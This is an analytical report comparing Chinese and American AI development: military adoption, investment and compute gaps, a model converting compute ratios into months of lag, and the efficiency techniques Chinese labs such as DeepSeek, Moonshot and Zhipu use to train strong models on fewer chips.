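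*Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds that the PLA is increasingly adopting models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and that at least some units have begun to use them for intelligence work. It also describes patents from Beihang University, which works closely with the PLA, for using DeepSeek to improve how drone swarms make decisions. But much of its evidence on adoption comes from CSET's procurement data, so the two reports do not independently confirm each other.

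According to the CNAS report, Chinese models are good enough for some intelligence analysis and planning, but not yet for wide military use. Large models need more power than most weapons can supply, and a reply from a distant data centre would arrive too late for a missile to use. Jamming and damaged sensors also make battlefields difficult for current AI. These limits apply to American models too. Targeting analysis, however, can be done away from the weapon, and the report says that Anthropic's Claude models reportedly helped with it in Iran in 2026, when US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

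### Why public benchmarks cannot rank military systems

*Red Lines* acknowledges that unclassified sources can't fully show how ready Chinese AI is for military use, but it uses two software benchmarks as a clue. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can fix complicated software problems, the leading Chinese models scored about 50%, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than 55%. These scores are reasonable evidence that Chinese models could help the PLA write software, but very weak evidence about military tasks such as which side could find a submarine first.

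A military system's performance depends not only on its language model but also on sensors, secret data, communications, old software and officers who know when to trust it. It also has to work against an enemy trying to deceive it, whereas a benchmark's questions stay the same. An army with a slightly worse model could easily have the better system if it had better data or had practised more. Probasco and colleagues similarly warn that the American lead in models does not guarantee that the US military will be better at using AI.

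CNAS argues that governments should worry less about how far behind Chinese models are and more about what those models can already do. This is the better approach for military planning, because a model that can help plan an attack on a power grid is a threat even if American models are more capable.

An AI model may benefit the military of a country other than the one that made it. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reports that Chinese researchers have used OpenAI and Anthropic models to train AI for defence. An American release could therefore improve a Chinese military system even if no Chinese developer had caught up.

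## How large the gap in money and compute is, and why the capability gap is smaller

In 2025 private investors put about 23 times as much money into American AI companies as into Chinese ones. If capability rose in proportion to money, Chinese models would be far worse than testers have found them. The capability gap is smaller partly because the gap in resources is less than 23 to 1, and partly because even a large gap in resources produces a fairly short lag when the whole field is improving very fast.

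### What the 23-to-1 figure counts

The figures behind this ratio appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which takes them from the investment database Quid. They cover private financing, such as venture capital and private equity, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. They exclude mergers, minority stakes and public share offerings, which together made up about 40% of the $582 billion of corporate AI investment worldwide in 2025.

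The ratio varies widely with the period and the definition, even within this one database. The 2024 figures here are back-calculated from the 2025 growth rates, which were 160% in the United States and 32% in China.

| Private investment | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| All AI, 2024 | About $110 billion | About $9 billion | 12 |
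| All AI, 2013 to 2025 | $757.3 billion | $131.8 billion | 6 |
| Generative AI only, 2025 | $163.6 billion | $1.5 billion | 110 |

A few huge deals drive the annual totals. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in March 2025 was more than three times the Chinese total for the whole year.

The ratio of 110 for generative AI reflects the largest omission in Quid's data, which is the money companies spend on research from their own revenue. Quid records investors' deals, so it misses this spending. Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for their models with income from their other businesses. Google and Meta fund much of their AI work in the same way, so the omission affects both countries.

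The figures also leave out Chinese state money, including the "government guidance funds" that Stanford HAI warns about. Chinese authorities set up these funds to earn a return while advancing official priorities. By one estimate, the funds invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. In March 2025 China announced another state fund, worth $138 billion, for AI and other advanced technologies. By comparison, the American government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI.

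The $184 billion is smaller than it sounds because it covers 24 years. If the funds had spent all of it in the last ten of those years, or $18.4 billion a year, and kept up that pace in 2025, adding the 2025 amount to China's private investment would lower the ratio from 23 to about 9. Even that may overstate China's investment, since some guidance funds may have joined deals that Quid already counts.

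### Capital spending and prices

Capital spending, the money companies put into data centres and their chips, is closer to what matters for building models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts capital spending by the large companies it tracks at $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In those six months the companies spent more than private investors put into American AI in all of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that capital spending by the biggest cloud and internet companies is growing by about 70% a year.

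Chinese figures are much patchier. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew on public reports that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. That four-to-one ratio is more relevant than the 23-to-one ratio because it includes the big companies that Quid mostly misses, but it is more than a year old.

Prices also differ between the two countries. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts pay for junior researchers at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. But computing costs more in China. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that Chinese companies pay about 60% more for it than they would without American restrictions.

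For at least one company, these differences roughly cancel out. Z.ai spent about 62% of its budget on compute and 23% on staff in the first half of 2025, according to accounts compiled by Epoch AI. If compute costs Z.ai 1.6 times as much as it costs an American rival, and staff cost half as much, then $100 of Z.ai's spending buys compute worth about $38 at American prices, staff worth $46 and other things worth $15, or about $100 in total. But Z.ai gets more people and fewer chips than an American company with the same budget.

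### Shares of the world's compute

Researchers usually measure compute in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. A million chips that are each 2.3 times as fast as an H100 count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Peak speed doesn't account for memory or the connections between chips, so two stocks of chips with the same total may not be equally useful.

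Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), the newest estimate of national shares, estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. That is a ratio of about seven. An older Epoch AI count of large computing clusters gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15% in May 2025, a ratio of five. The newer estimate is based on customs records and domestic production instead of clusters, so the higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the gap widened.

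Estimates of China's share could be too low. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch's cluster data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only systems that researchers could verify. China AI Dispatch's *The Dark Pool* argues that standard methods miss much of China's compute, which it suggests may total 1,882 exaflops. An H100 performs about a million billion 16-bit operations per second, or a thousandth of an exaflop, so that total equals roughly 1.9 million H100s. But the usual estimates are already that high. Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and 10% of that is two million. ChinaTalk's estimate for China was higher still, at 2.5 to 2.8 million.

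These national totals are small beside what individual American companies use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five American developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
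| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Together they used about six million H100-equivalents, two to three times as many as all of China had. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. That estimate is about right if China has two million H100-equivalents and somewhat exaggerated if ChinaTalk's higher figure is correct.

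China also has to divide its chips among many companies. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. A Chinese developer with Horinger to itself would have had less than a twentieth of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

### Justin Lin's tenfold to hundredfold gap

Justin Lin of Alibaba's Qwen team gave a much larger figure at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing in January 2026. Lin said American compute may exceed "ours by one to two orders of magnitude", a factor of 10 to 100, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Business Today (2026) reports that people at Tencent and Zhipu were similarly pessimistic about China's chances of overtaking the leading American companies.

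If Lin meant the two countries' total compute, the claim conflicts with the estimates of five to seven. It fits much better as a comparison between laboratories. Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2025. Z.ai spent $192 million in the first half of that year, and the Shanghai developer MiniMax spent $180 million in the first nine months. If both Chinese companies kept spending at the same rate for the rest of the year, Anthropic spent about 18 times as much as Z.ai and 28 times as much as MiniMax. The true ratios were probably a little smaller, because fast-growing companies tend to spend more later in the year.

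So the lower half of Lin's range describes China's specialist start-ups quite well. Alibaba and ByteDance have much more money than Z.ai or MiniMax, and a hundredfold gap between either of the larger companies and OpenAI would be hard to reconcile with the national totals. Tenfold is a reasonable working figure for the gap between a strong Chinese laboratory and a leading American one, but nobody outside the companies can know the exact figure.

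### Where the money goes

Only part of an AI company's budget makes its next model better. Epoch AI's breakdown covers different periods for the three companies, so the proportions are more comparable than the amounts:

| Spending, in millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
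| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

The spending gap is widest in serving users. On an annualized basis, Anthropic spent about 150 times as much as Z.ai on serving users, but only about 11 times as much on compute for research and training. A company with many paying customers needs many chips to answer their requests, and those chips do little to improve the model while they are doing so.

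Newer figures show Anthropic putting even more into research. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and at most 27% of that went to serving customers, compared with up to 44% a year earlier. At least $5.9 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025.

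Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs. Experiments are training runs, usually smaller ones, that test whether an idea works and whether it still works at a larger scale. Many experiments fail, and the company that tries an idea first uses compute on the failed ones.

A company that follows can skip some of this cost. One participant in the discussion ChinaTalk published said Chinese teams are confident they can work out a method within months once somebody has proved it possible, but are less willing to try problems such as long-term memory, where nobody knows whether a solution exists. Fast copying has happened before. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning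 models within months of OpenAI's first one.

But copying has limits, as Epoch AI points out in *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing in that time. Large American companies can also easily copy Chinese methods, since Chinese developers publish so many of them. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they still have to do their own research despite what they learn from others.

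The extra American compute also has uses that don't affect test scores. In May 2025 RAND forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that the country with more chips would still gain more from AI across its economy. The forecast was wrong on Epoch's index, where the best Chinese models were still about seven months behind in November. The argument about chips has held up better, since Moonshot and even Anthropic have had more demand than their compute could serve.

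### How a compute gap becomes a lag in months

A simple model shows how a company with a tenth of the compute can be less than a year behind. Suppose the leader's effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of its training methods, grows by a factor of g every year. Suppose a second developer always has 1/r as much. The second developer reaches the leader's current level after L years, when growth has made up for the gap:

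g^L = r, so L = ln r / ln g

g is the yearly growth in computing power multiplied by the yearly growth in efficiency. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. The best efficiency figure available here is second-hand. The Longterm Wiki reports that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, which makes methods about 2.8 times as efficient each year. Total growth is therefore about 11 times a year.

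Quadrupling may be too fast for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. With that rate and the same gain in efficiency, effective compute grows about seven times a year, and the lags become longer:

| Ratio of compute (r) | What the ratio describes | Lag if compute grows 4× a year | Lag if compute grows 2.5× a year |
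|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Spending on AI chips, 2025 | 7 months | 9 months |
| 7 | National shares of compute | 10 months | 12 months |
| 10 | Lower end of Lin's range | 11 months | 14 months |
| 23 | Private investment, 2025 | 16 months | 19 months |
| 100 | Upper end of Lin's range | 23 months | 28 months |

The lag depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, so it grows much more slowly than the ratio itself. At the faster growth rate, each tenfold increase in the ratio adds 11 months to the lag. The investment ratio rose from 12 to 23 in a single year, but even if the compute ratio had grown by the same factor, the lag would have increased by only about three months.

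The model makes the strong assumption that both developers use equally efficient methods at any moment. If the second developer instead adopts each new method six months late, the lag grows by about two and a half months. The model also makes the strong assumption that only effective compute matters, so it doesn't account for a company that has unusually good researchers or concentrates on a few kinds of task.

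The estimate also assumes that the ratio of compute stays the same. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the leader's compute quadrupled every year while a Chinese rival's tripled, the lag would grow by nearly a month and a half each year.

The efficiency rate is the least certain number. The Longterm Wiki gives a range of five to 14 months for the halving time, and that uncertainty alone means the lag for a tenfold gap could be between nine and 14 months.

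Investment is a particularly poor value for r because money takes time to become compute. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. Much of the money that investors put into American companies in 2025 may therefore have had little effect on the models that testers compared in the summer of 2026, and some of its effect on the lag may be still to come.

### What a lag of four to eight months implies

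The formula can also convert a lag into a ratio of effective compute. At the faster growth rate, a four-month lag corresponds to a ratio of about 2.2, and an eight-month lag to about 5. Chinese developers are therefore performing as if they had between a fifth and almost half of the leaders' effective compute.

How surprising this is depends on the real gap in compute. If a leading American laboratory has ten times the compute of a strong Chinese one, the Chinese laboratory must be making up for a factor of 2 to 4.5 in some other way. If the relevant ratio is only four, as the reports on chip spending suggest, there may be almost nothing left to explain.

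As a rough check, Anthropic's compute for research and training was about 11 times Z.ai's in 2025, which gives a predicted lag of 12 months. CAISI and Epoch AI put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about six to eight months behind, so the company seems to have made up for a factor of two or three in compute. Efficient model designs could account for some of that, and so could distillation, which is training on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold. A factor of two or three is well within that range, so it can be explained without China having a large secret advantage.

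China could also shorten the lag by giving more of its chips to one developer. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a single Chinese project gathers 10% of the world's compute while the leading American one has 15 to 20%. The formula then gives a lag of two to three and a half months, close to the three to six months in the scenario. The group expected this concentration to begin in 2026, but Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are still competing with one another.

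### Whether data, talent or electricity can make up the difference

Data is the least convincing of the strengths that many people expect to make up for China's shortage of chips. The argument is that a huge population and extensive surveillance give Chinese developers more to train on. Qian replies that raw data matters mainly in pre-training, which SemiAnalysis expects to take only 7% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026. Post-training needs specialised material, such as difficult tasks with answers that can be checked reliably. China's industry for producing this material is young, and Chinese developers still buy some of what they need.

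Qian notes that apps such as WeChat keep outside companies from collecting their data, but Tencent, which owns WeChat, has that data, and no American company can get it. That doesn't help DeepSeek or Moonshot, though, and chat messages probably contain little that would teach a model to repair software. American companies may have the advantage in data from real use, because developers who pay for Claude or ChatGPT bring their hardest problems to the company's own service. Moonshot gets no data when somebody runs Kimi K3 on a private server.

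The case for China's talent is stronger. The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, mostly in the latest year, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Some prominent researchers have returned to China, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. *Topology of "China AI"* argues instead that China's real advantage is the enormous skilled workforce that builds and runs data centres and networks.

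Qian answers that a few famous returnees don't amount to a brain drain. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. Qian also puts salaries at Chinese laboratories at roughly an eighth of American ones, a much wider gap than Epoch AI found for junior staff, and says the shortage of compute makes Chinese jobs less attractive because researchers can't try as many ideas.

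The best reply to Qian is that the 87 researchers had already settled in the United States by 2019, while the 89% fall is in new arrivals, so both figures can be right. The United States could keep nearly all its current researchers and still slowly lose its advantage, as fewer young researchers come to replace those who retire or leave. That would take many years, so Qian is probably right that it won't change who leads in the near future.

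The AI Futures Project doubts that more talent would help China much, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model, increasing the pool of top researchers a thousandfold speeds up progress only 25 times, so it expects a two- to fourfold advantage in talent to make almost no difference. That doesn't quite follow, because the first few extra researchers usually help more than the last few hundred. If the returns followed a simple power law, four times the talent would speed up progress by about 1.9 times. A better reason for doubt is that Chinese companies haven't hired on that scale. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had only a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic. Its good results with so few people suggest that the number of engineers in China has little to do with the number working on its best models.

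Electricity is China's clearest advantage. China generates about twice as much as the United States, and its spare capacity has never fallen below 80% of what it needs, according to The Next Web. Qian's main objection is that power is no use without chips, but he also notes that China has less electricity per person.

The figures for Horinger support Qian. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of power for its computers, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Huawei's site needs about twice as much power for the same computing, which plentiful electricity makes tolerable. But electricity is a small part of the cost. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running Horinger's computers at full power for a year would cost about $150 million, compared with $6.4 billion to build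 and equip the site.

The more serious argument is about the supply of power. A company that can't connect a new data centre to the grid can't use its chips there, however little the power would cost. The Next Web reports that decades of underinvestment in the American grid could hold back new AI data centres. Grid limits have not yet cancelled out the American lead in chips, and the AI Futures Project expects the United States to find enough power through 2028. It is less confident about the 2030s. It thinks China could be mass-producing its own advanced chips early in that decade, or late in the decade if the United States tightens its controls. China could then use its spare electricity, and the compute gap could shrink quickly if the American grid still couldn't keep up.

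## How Chinese developers got strong models from fewer high-end chips

Chinese developers have published many of their methods for saving compute in some detail. The methods reduce calculation, memory use, or traffic between chips. Reducing one doesn't automatically reduce the others, so the large percentage savings in technical reports rarely translate into equally large savings on a whole model.

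### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary "dense" language model, every token passes through every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model splits the largest part of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. In most of Kimi K3's layers, a small component called the router scores 896 experts for each token. The 16 with the highest scores process the token, and the layer combines their results. The newsletter article *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that two more experts process every token so that the others don't each have to learn the same common patterns.

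All the best-known Chinese models work this way. The sizes below come from their developers' technical reports, including *Kimi K2* (2025), from Moonshot, and *GLM-5* (Zeng, Lv and colleagues, 2026), from Zhipu and Tsinghua University.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Used for each token | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
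| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

This reduces the computation needed to train and run a model. V4 Pro needs about 3% of the computation per token that a dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would need. The practical reduction is smaller, because a dense model could probably reach the same quality with far fewer parameters. The design still needs as much memory as a dense model of the same size, because every expert has to be loaded in case the router picks it. K3 therefore needs dozens of linked processors even though it uses less than 4% of its parameters at a time.

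The method works badly if the router keeps choosing the same experts. Those experts learn more and score even higher, while the rest stop improving and the chips that hold them sit mostly idle. In V3, DeepSeek added a correction to each expert's score. The correction goes down by a fixed step when the expert gets too many tokens and up by the same step when it gets too few. With almost 900 experts, fixed steps either overshoot or take too long. Moonshot instead uses the scores from one batch to calculate the correction that would have given each expert its fair share of tokens, and applies it to the next batch. It also halves the data sent to the experts for each token.

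Moonshot used its efficiency gains to build a larger model rather than to lower its computing costs. K3 uses more than three times as many parameters per token as K2.

### Compressed attention memory

Attention is the part of a model that lets each new token draw on earlier ones. For every token, the model computes a "key", which it uses to calculate how relevant the token is to later ones, and a "value", which carries the token's content. The model stores both to avoid recomputing them at every step. This store, the KV cache, grows with every token and takes up a lot of memory when the text is long.

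DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores one short list of numbers per token and rebuilds the keys and values from it when needed. K3 uses this method in about a quarter of its layers. Each of those layers stores 576 numbers, or 1,152 bytes, per token. Storing separate keys and values for each of a layer's 96 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention calculation, would take 49,152 bytes, more than 42 times as much.

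But few developers would build the wasteful version. A common alternative, grouped-query attention, already reduces storage by having several heads share their keys and values. The version that Zeng and colleagues tested stores 2,048 numbers per token, only 3.6 times as many as the compressed method. For Ring-2.5-1T, another Chinese model, *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) puts the saving over grouped-query attention at about 4.5 times. A factor of about four is therefore the better estimate of how much a developer reduces storage by switching.

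Saving memory this way also requires more calculation. When GLM-5 writes an answer, each comparison between tokens involves 576 numbers instead of 128, so Zhipu cut the number of heads by a third. Moonshot similarly gave K2 64 heads, compared with V3's 128. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), doubling K2's heads would have increased calculation by 83% on a text of 128,000 tokens, while reducing the model's prediction error by only 0.5 to 1.2%.

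The compressed method can also reduce accuracy. In Zhipu's experiments, it lowered the score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 38.5 to 33.5. A change to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, raised the score to 36.7.

V4 goes further by merging the stored entries of neighbouring tokens. Some layers merge a few tokens into one entry and others merge many more. The most recent tokens stay separate because they usually matter most. DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4 Pro needs 27% as much calculation per token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache. The saving would be much smaller for a short question, where attention accounts for little of the work.

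### Sparse attention

With full attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes DeepSeek's sparse attention, which avoids most of these comparisons. A small component called the indexer quickly scores each earlier token for relevance, and the model applies full attention only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. At the end of a text of 128K tokens (131,072), that is one earlier token in 64.

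The total saving is much less than 64-fold, because the indexer still has to score every earlier token. Scoring takes little computation because the indexer has few heads and can use 8-bit numbers, but the work still quadruples when the text doubles in length. Zeng and colleagues report that sparse attention cuts attention computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) notes that Z.ai reduced the indexer's work in GLM-5.2 by having each group of four layers share one indexer.

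DeepSeek added sparse attention to an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. It first froze the model and trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to predict which earlier tokens full attention would weight most heavily. It then trained the whole model on another 943.7 billion tokens to adapt it to sparse attention. Zhipu later used DeepSeek's published method for GLM-5, with 20 billion tokens in the second stage, about 2% as many.

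Zhipu also compared several ways to make attention more efficient, using RULER, a test of whether a model can find and use information in a long text. A "sliding window" layer uses only the last few thousand tokens.

| Change to the model | Score at 128K tokens, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window in alternate layers | 75.3 | 44.9 |
| Sliding window in carefully chosen layers | 75.3 | 69.6 |
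| Linear attention (Gated DeltaNet) | 75.3 | 64.0 |
| Linear attention (Zhipu's simpler version) | 75.3 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek's sparse attention | 79.2 | 78.9 |

The last row is for a different model, so only the size of its drop can be compared with the other rows. Sparse attention did best by a wide margin, but Zhipu's description of it as "lossless by construction" is too strong, because a layer can't use a relevant token that the indexer misses. On GLM-5's own base model, one long-text question-answering test fell from 66.3 to 63.0 after the switch to sparse attention, while another rose from 79.7 to 86.0.

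### Linear attention

Moonshot bet on linear attention, the approach that lost accuracy in Zhipu's experiments. Each head replaces its growing cache with a fixed table of 128 by 128 numbers, S. In the simplest version, each new token adds its key k and value v to the table, and the model reads the table with a query q, which represents what the token is looking for:

new S = old S + k vᵀ

output = qᵀ S

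Reading and updating the table takes the same work at the millionth token as at the tenth, but because everything goes into the same table, old entries blur together. K3's version first fades each row of the table at its own rate, so that outdated information disappears. It then removes what the table currently returns for the new token's key before writing the new value.

Even so, a table of fixed size can't hold every detail of a million tokens. K3 therefore combines 69 linear layers with 24 layers of full attention, which use the compressed cache. The linear layers use about 222 MiB of memory per text at any length, and the full-attention layers add 27 KiB per token. With compressed full attention in all 93 layers, K3 would need 105 KiB per token. At a million tokens, the mixture needs about 28 gigabytes instead of 107, though it uses more memory on texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens.

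Before Moonshot used the idea in K3, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Kimi Linear* on a model with 48 billion parameters. With a million tokens of context, the model produced text up to six times as fast as one with full attention, and its cache was up to 75% smaller. The model also scored higher on every task they evaluated.

Moonshot's results seem to contradict Zhipu's. The most likely explanation is that Zhipu converted a model that had already learned to rely on full attention, while Moonshot trained its model with linear layers from the start. Moonshot's linear layers also fade each row of the table at its own rate, whereas the Gated DeltaNet method that Zhipu tried uses one rate for the whole table.

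### Low-precision arithmetic

Models have traditionally used 16 bits for each number. Using four bits instead cuts both storage space and data traffic to a quarter. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 terabytes at four. The actual file is 1.56 terabytes, presumably because some parts need more precision.

Rounding a finished model this coarsely can damage it. Developers therefore round the weights whenever the model computes an answer during training, so that the model learns weights that still work after rounding. Moonshot did this throughout K3's post-training, and Zhipu did it in the first stage of GLM-5's post-training. DeepSeek uses 4-bit numbers for V4's experts, which hold most of the parameters.

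Four-bit weights mainly save memory and data traffic. DeepSeek notes that current chips multiply 4-bit numbers by 8-bit ones no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, though future chips could do the mixed multiplication a third more efficiently. The earlier move from 16 bits to eight did speed up calculation. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia's chips of that generation can do about twice as fast as 16-bit.

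### Overlapping communication with calculation

A large model's experts are spread across many chips. For each layer, the system has to send tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts, carry out two rounds of multiplication, and send the results back. If it does these steps one after another, the processors are idle during every transfer.

For V4, DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups. While one group calculates, the next group's tokens are arriving and the previous group's results are leaving. This hides the transfers completely as long as the connections are fast enough:

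chip's operations per second / bytes transferred per second ≤ operations needed / bytes needed

In V4 Pro, each token sent to an expert needs 6,144 operations for every byte transferred. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second therefore needs a connection of about 163 gigabytes a second, and a faster connection would bring little benefit.

The overlap saves time only by reducing waiting, since the amounts of calculation and data stay the same. In ordinary use, DeepSeek measured a speed-up of 1.5 to 1.73 times over well-optimized software without the overlap. The speed-up was up to 1.96 times when the system handled only a few requests at once, as often happens in reinforcement learning.

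### Reinforcement learning without a value model

Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which each attempt at a task earns a reward. To judge whether an attempt went better than expected, developers commonly train a second model, called a value model, to predict the reward. It can be as large as the main model, so it uses a lot of memory and computation.

DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), needs no value model. The model answers the same question several times, and the group's average serves as the expectation:

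advantage of an answer = its reward − the group's average reward

Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

DeepSeek used GRPO for R1, V3.2 and V4, and Zhipu uses a modified version with 32 answers per question. Generating those answers takes compute, which is wasted when a question's answers are all right or all wrong, because each reward then equals the average and the model learns nothing. Zhipu therefore concentrates on problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2, could solve.

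Savings in post-training matter more than they used to. Post-training took less than 0.2% of the chip time for DeepSeek-V3. A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* put the new model's post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training.

### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million paid for

The best-known number in this whole debate comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, from December 2024:

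2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per chip-hour = $5.576 million

Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The $2 was an assumed rental price.

DeepSeek said the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, the cost of collecting and preparing data, and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, so the run took about 57 days. Renting those chips for a full year at the same price would have cost about $36 million, and a company that develops models needs chips all year.

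The figure became famous a month later, when R1 came out. It covers a single training run for V3, not the further training that turned V3 into R1. People compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres, although that money was for equipment that would support many years of research and customer service.

A fairer comparison is with another training run. In January 2025 Dario Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released six months before V3, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so V3 was several times cheaper. If methods become 2.8 times as efficient every year, six months of progress would make training about 1.7 times cheaper. The remaining saving is still a considerable achievement, but it is far smaller than the hundredfold saving many people imagined.

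### The nearest equivalent for a 2026 model

V3's figure can be used to estimate the costs of newer models. Pre-training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so multiplying a model's active parameters by its training tokens, then dividing by the same product for V3, shows how much larger its run was. The costs below assume the same price and speed per chip as V3's.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Calculation compared with V3 | Cost at V3's rate |
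|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 1 | $5.6 million |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 0.9 | $5.1 million |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 2.1 | $11.6 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 0.8 | $4.2 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 3.0 | $16.5 million |

The nearest equivalent to the famous number is about $16 million for V4 Pro, or $18 million if post-training added 10%. The true cost could easily be twice or half as much, since chips and prices have changed and the rule ignores some of the computation that attention needs. For K3, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* points out that Moonshot disclosed neither the number of active parameters nor the training data at launch. Moonshot's later technical report gave 104 billion active parameters. If K3 trained on as many tokens as V4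 Pro, the same method gives about $35 million.

These estimates omit everything the original omits. The $11.6 million for GLM-5 is about a sixteenth of what Z.ai spent on compute for research and training in the first half of 2025 alone.

V4 Flash is perhaps the most impressive entry. By this estimate, it took less computation to pre-train than V3, yet DeepSeek found that its base model beat the base model of V3.2, an improved version of V3, on most benchmarks.

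### Training and running models on Huawei's chips

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. News reports often don't distinguish between training a model on them and running a finished one. Running a model is much easier than training it, because the weights don't change and fewer chips have to stay synchronized.

| Model | What developers have documented on Ascend chips |
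|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei trained it entirely on about 6,000 of them |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash | An outside institute trained the finished models further; DeepSeek tested its overlap method |
| GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 | Z.ai adapted them to run on Ascend and other Chinese chips |

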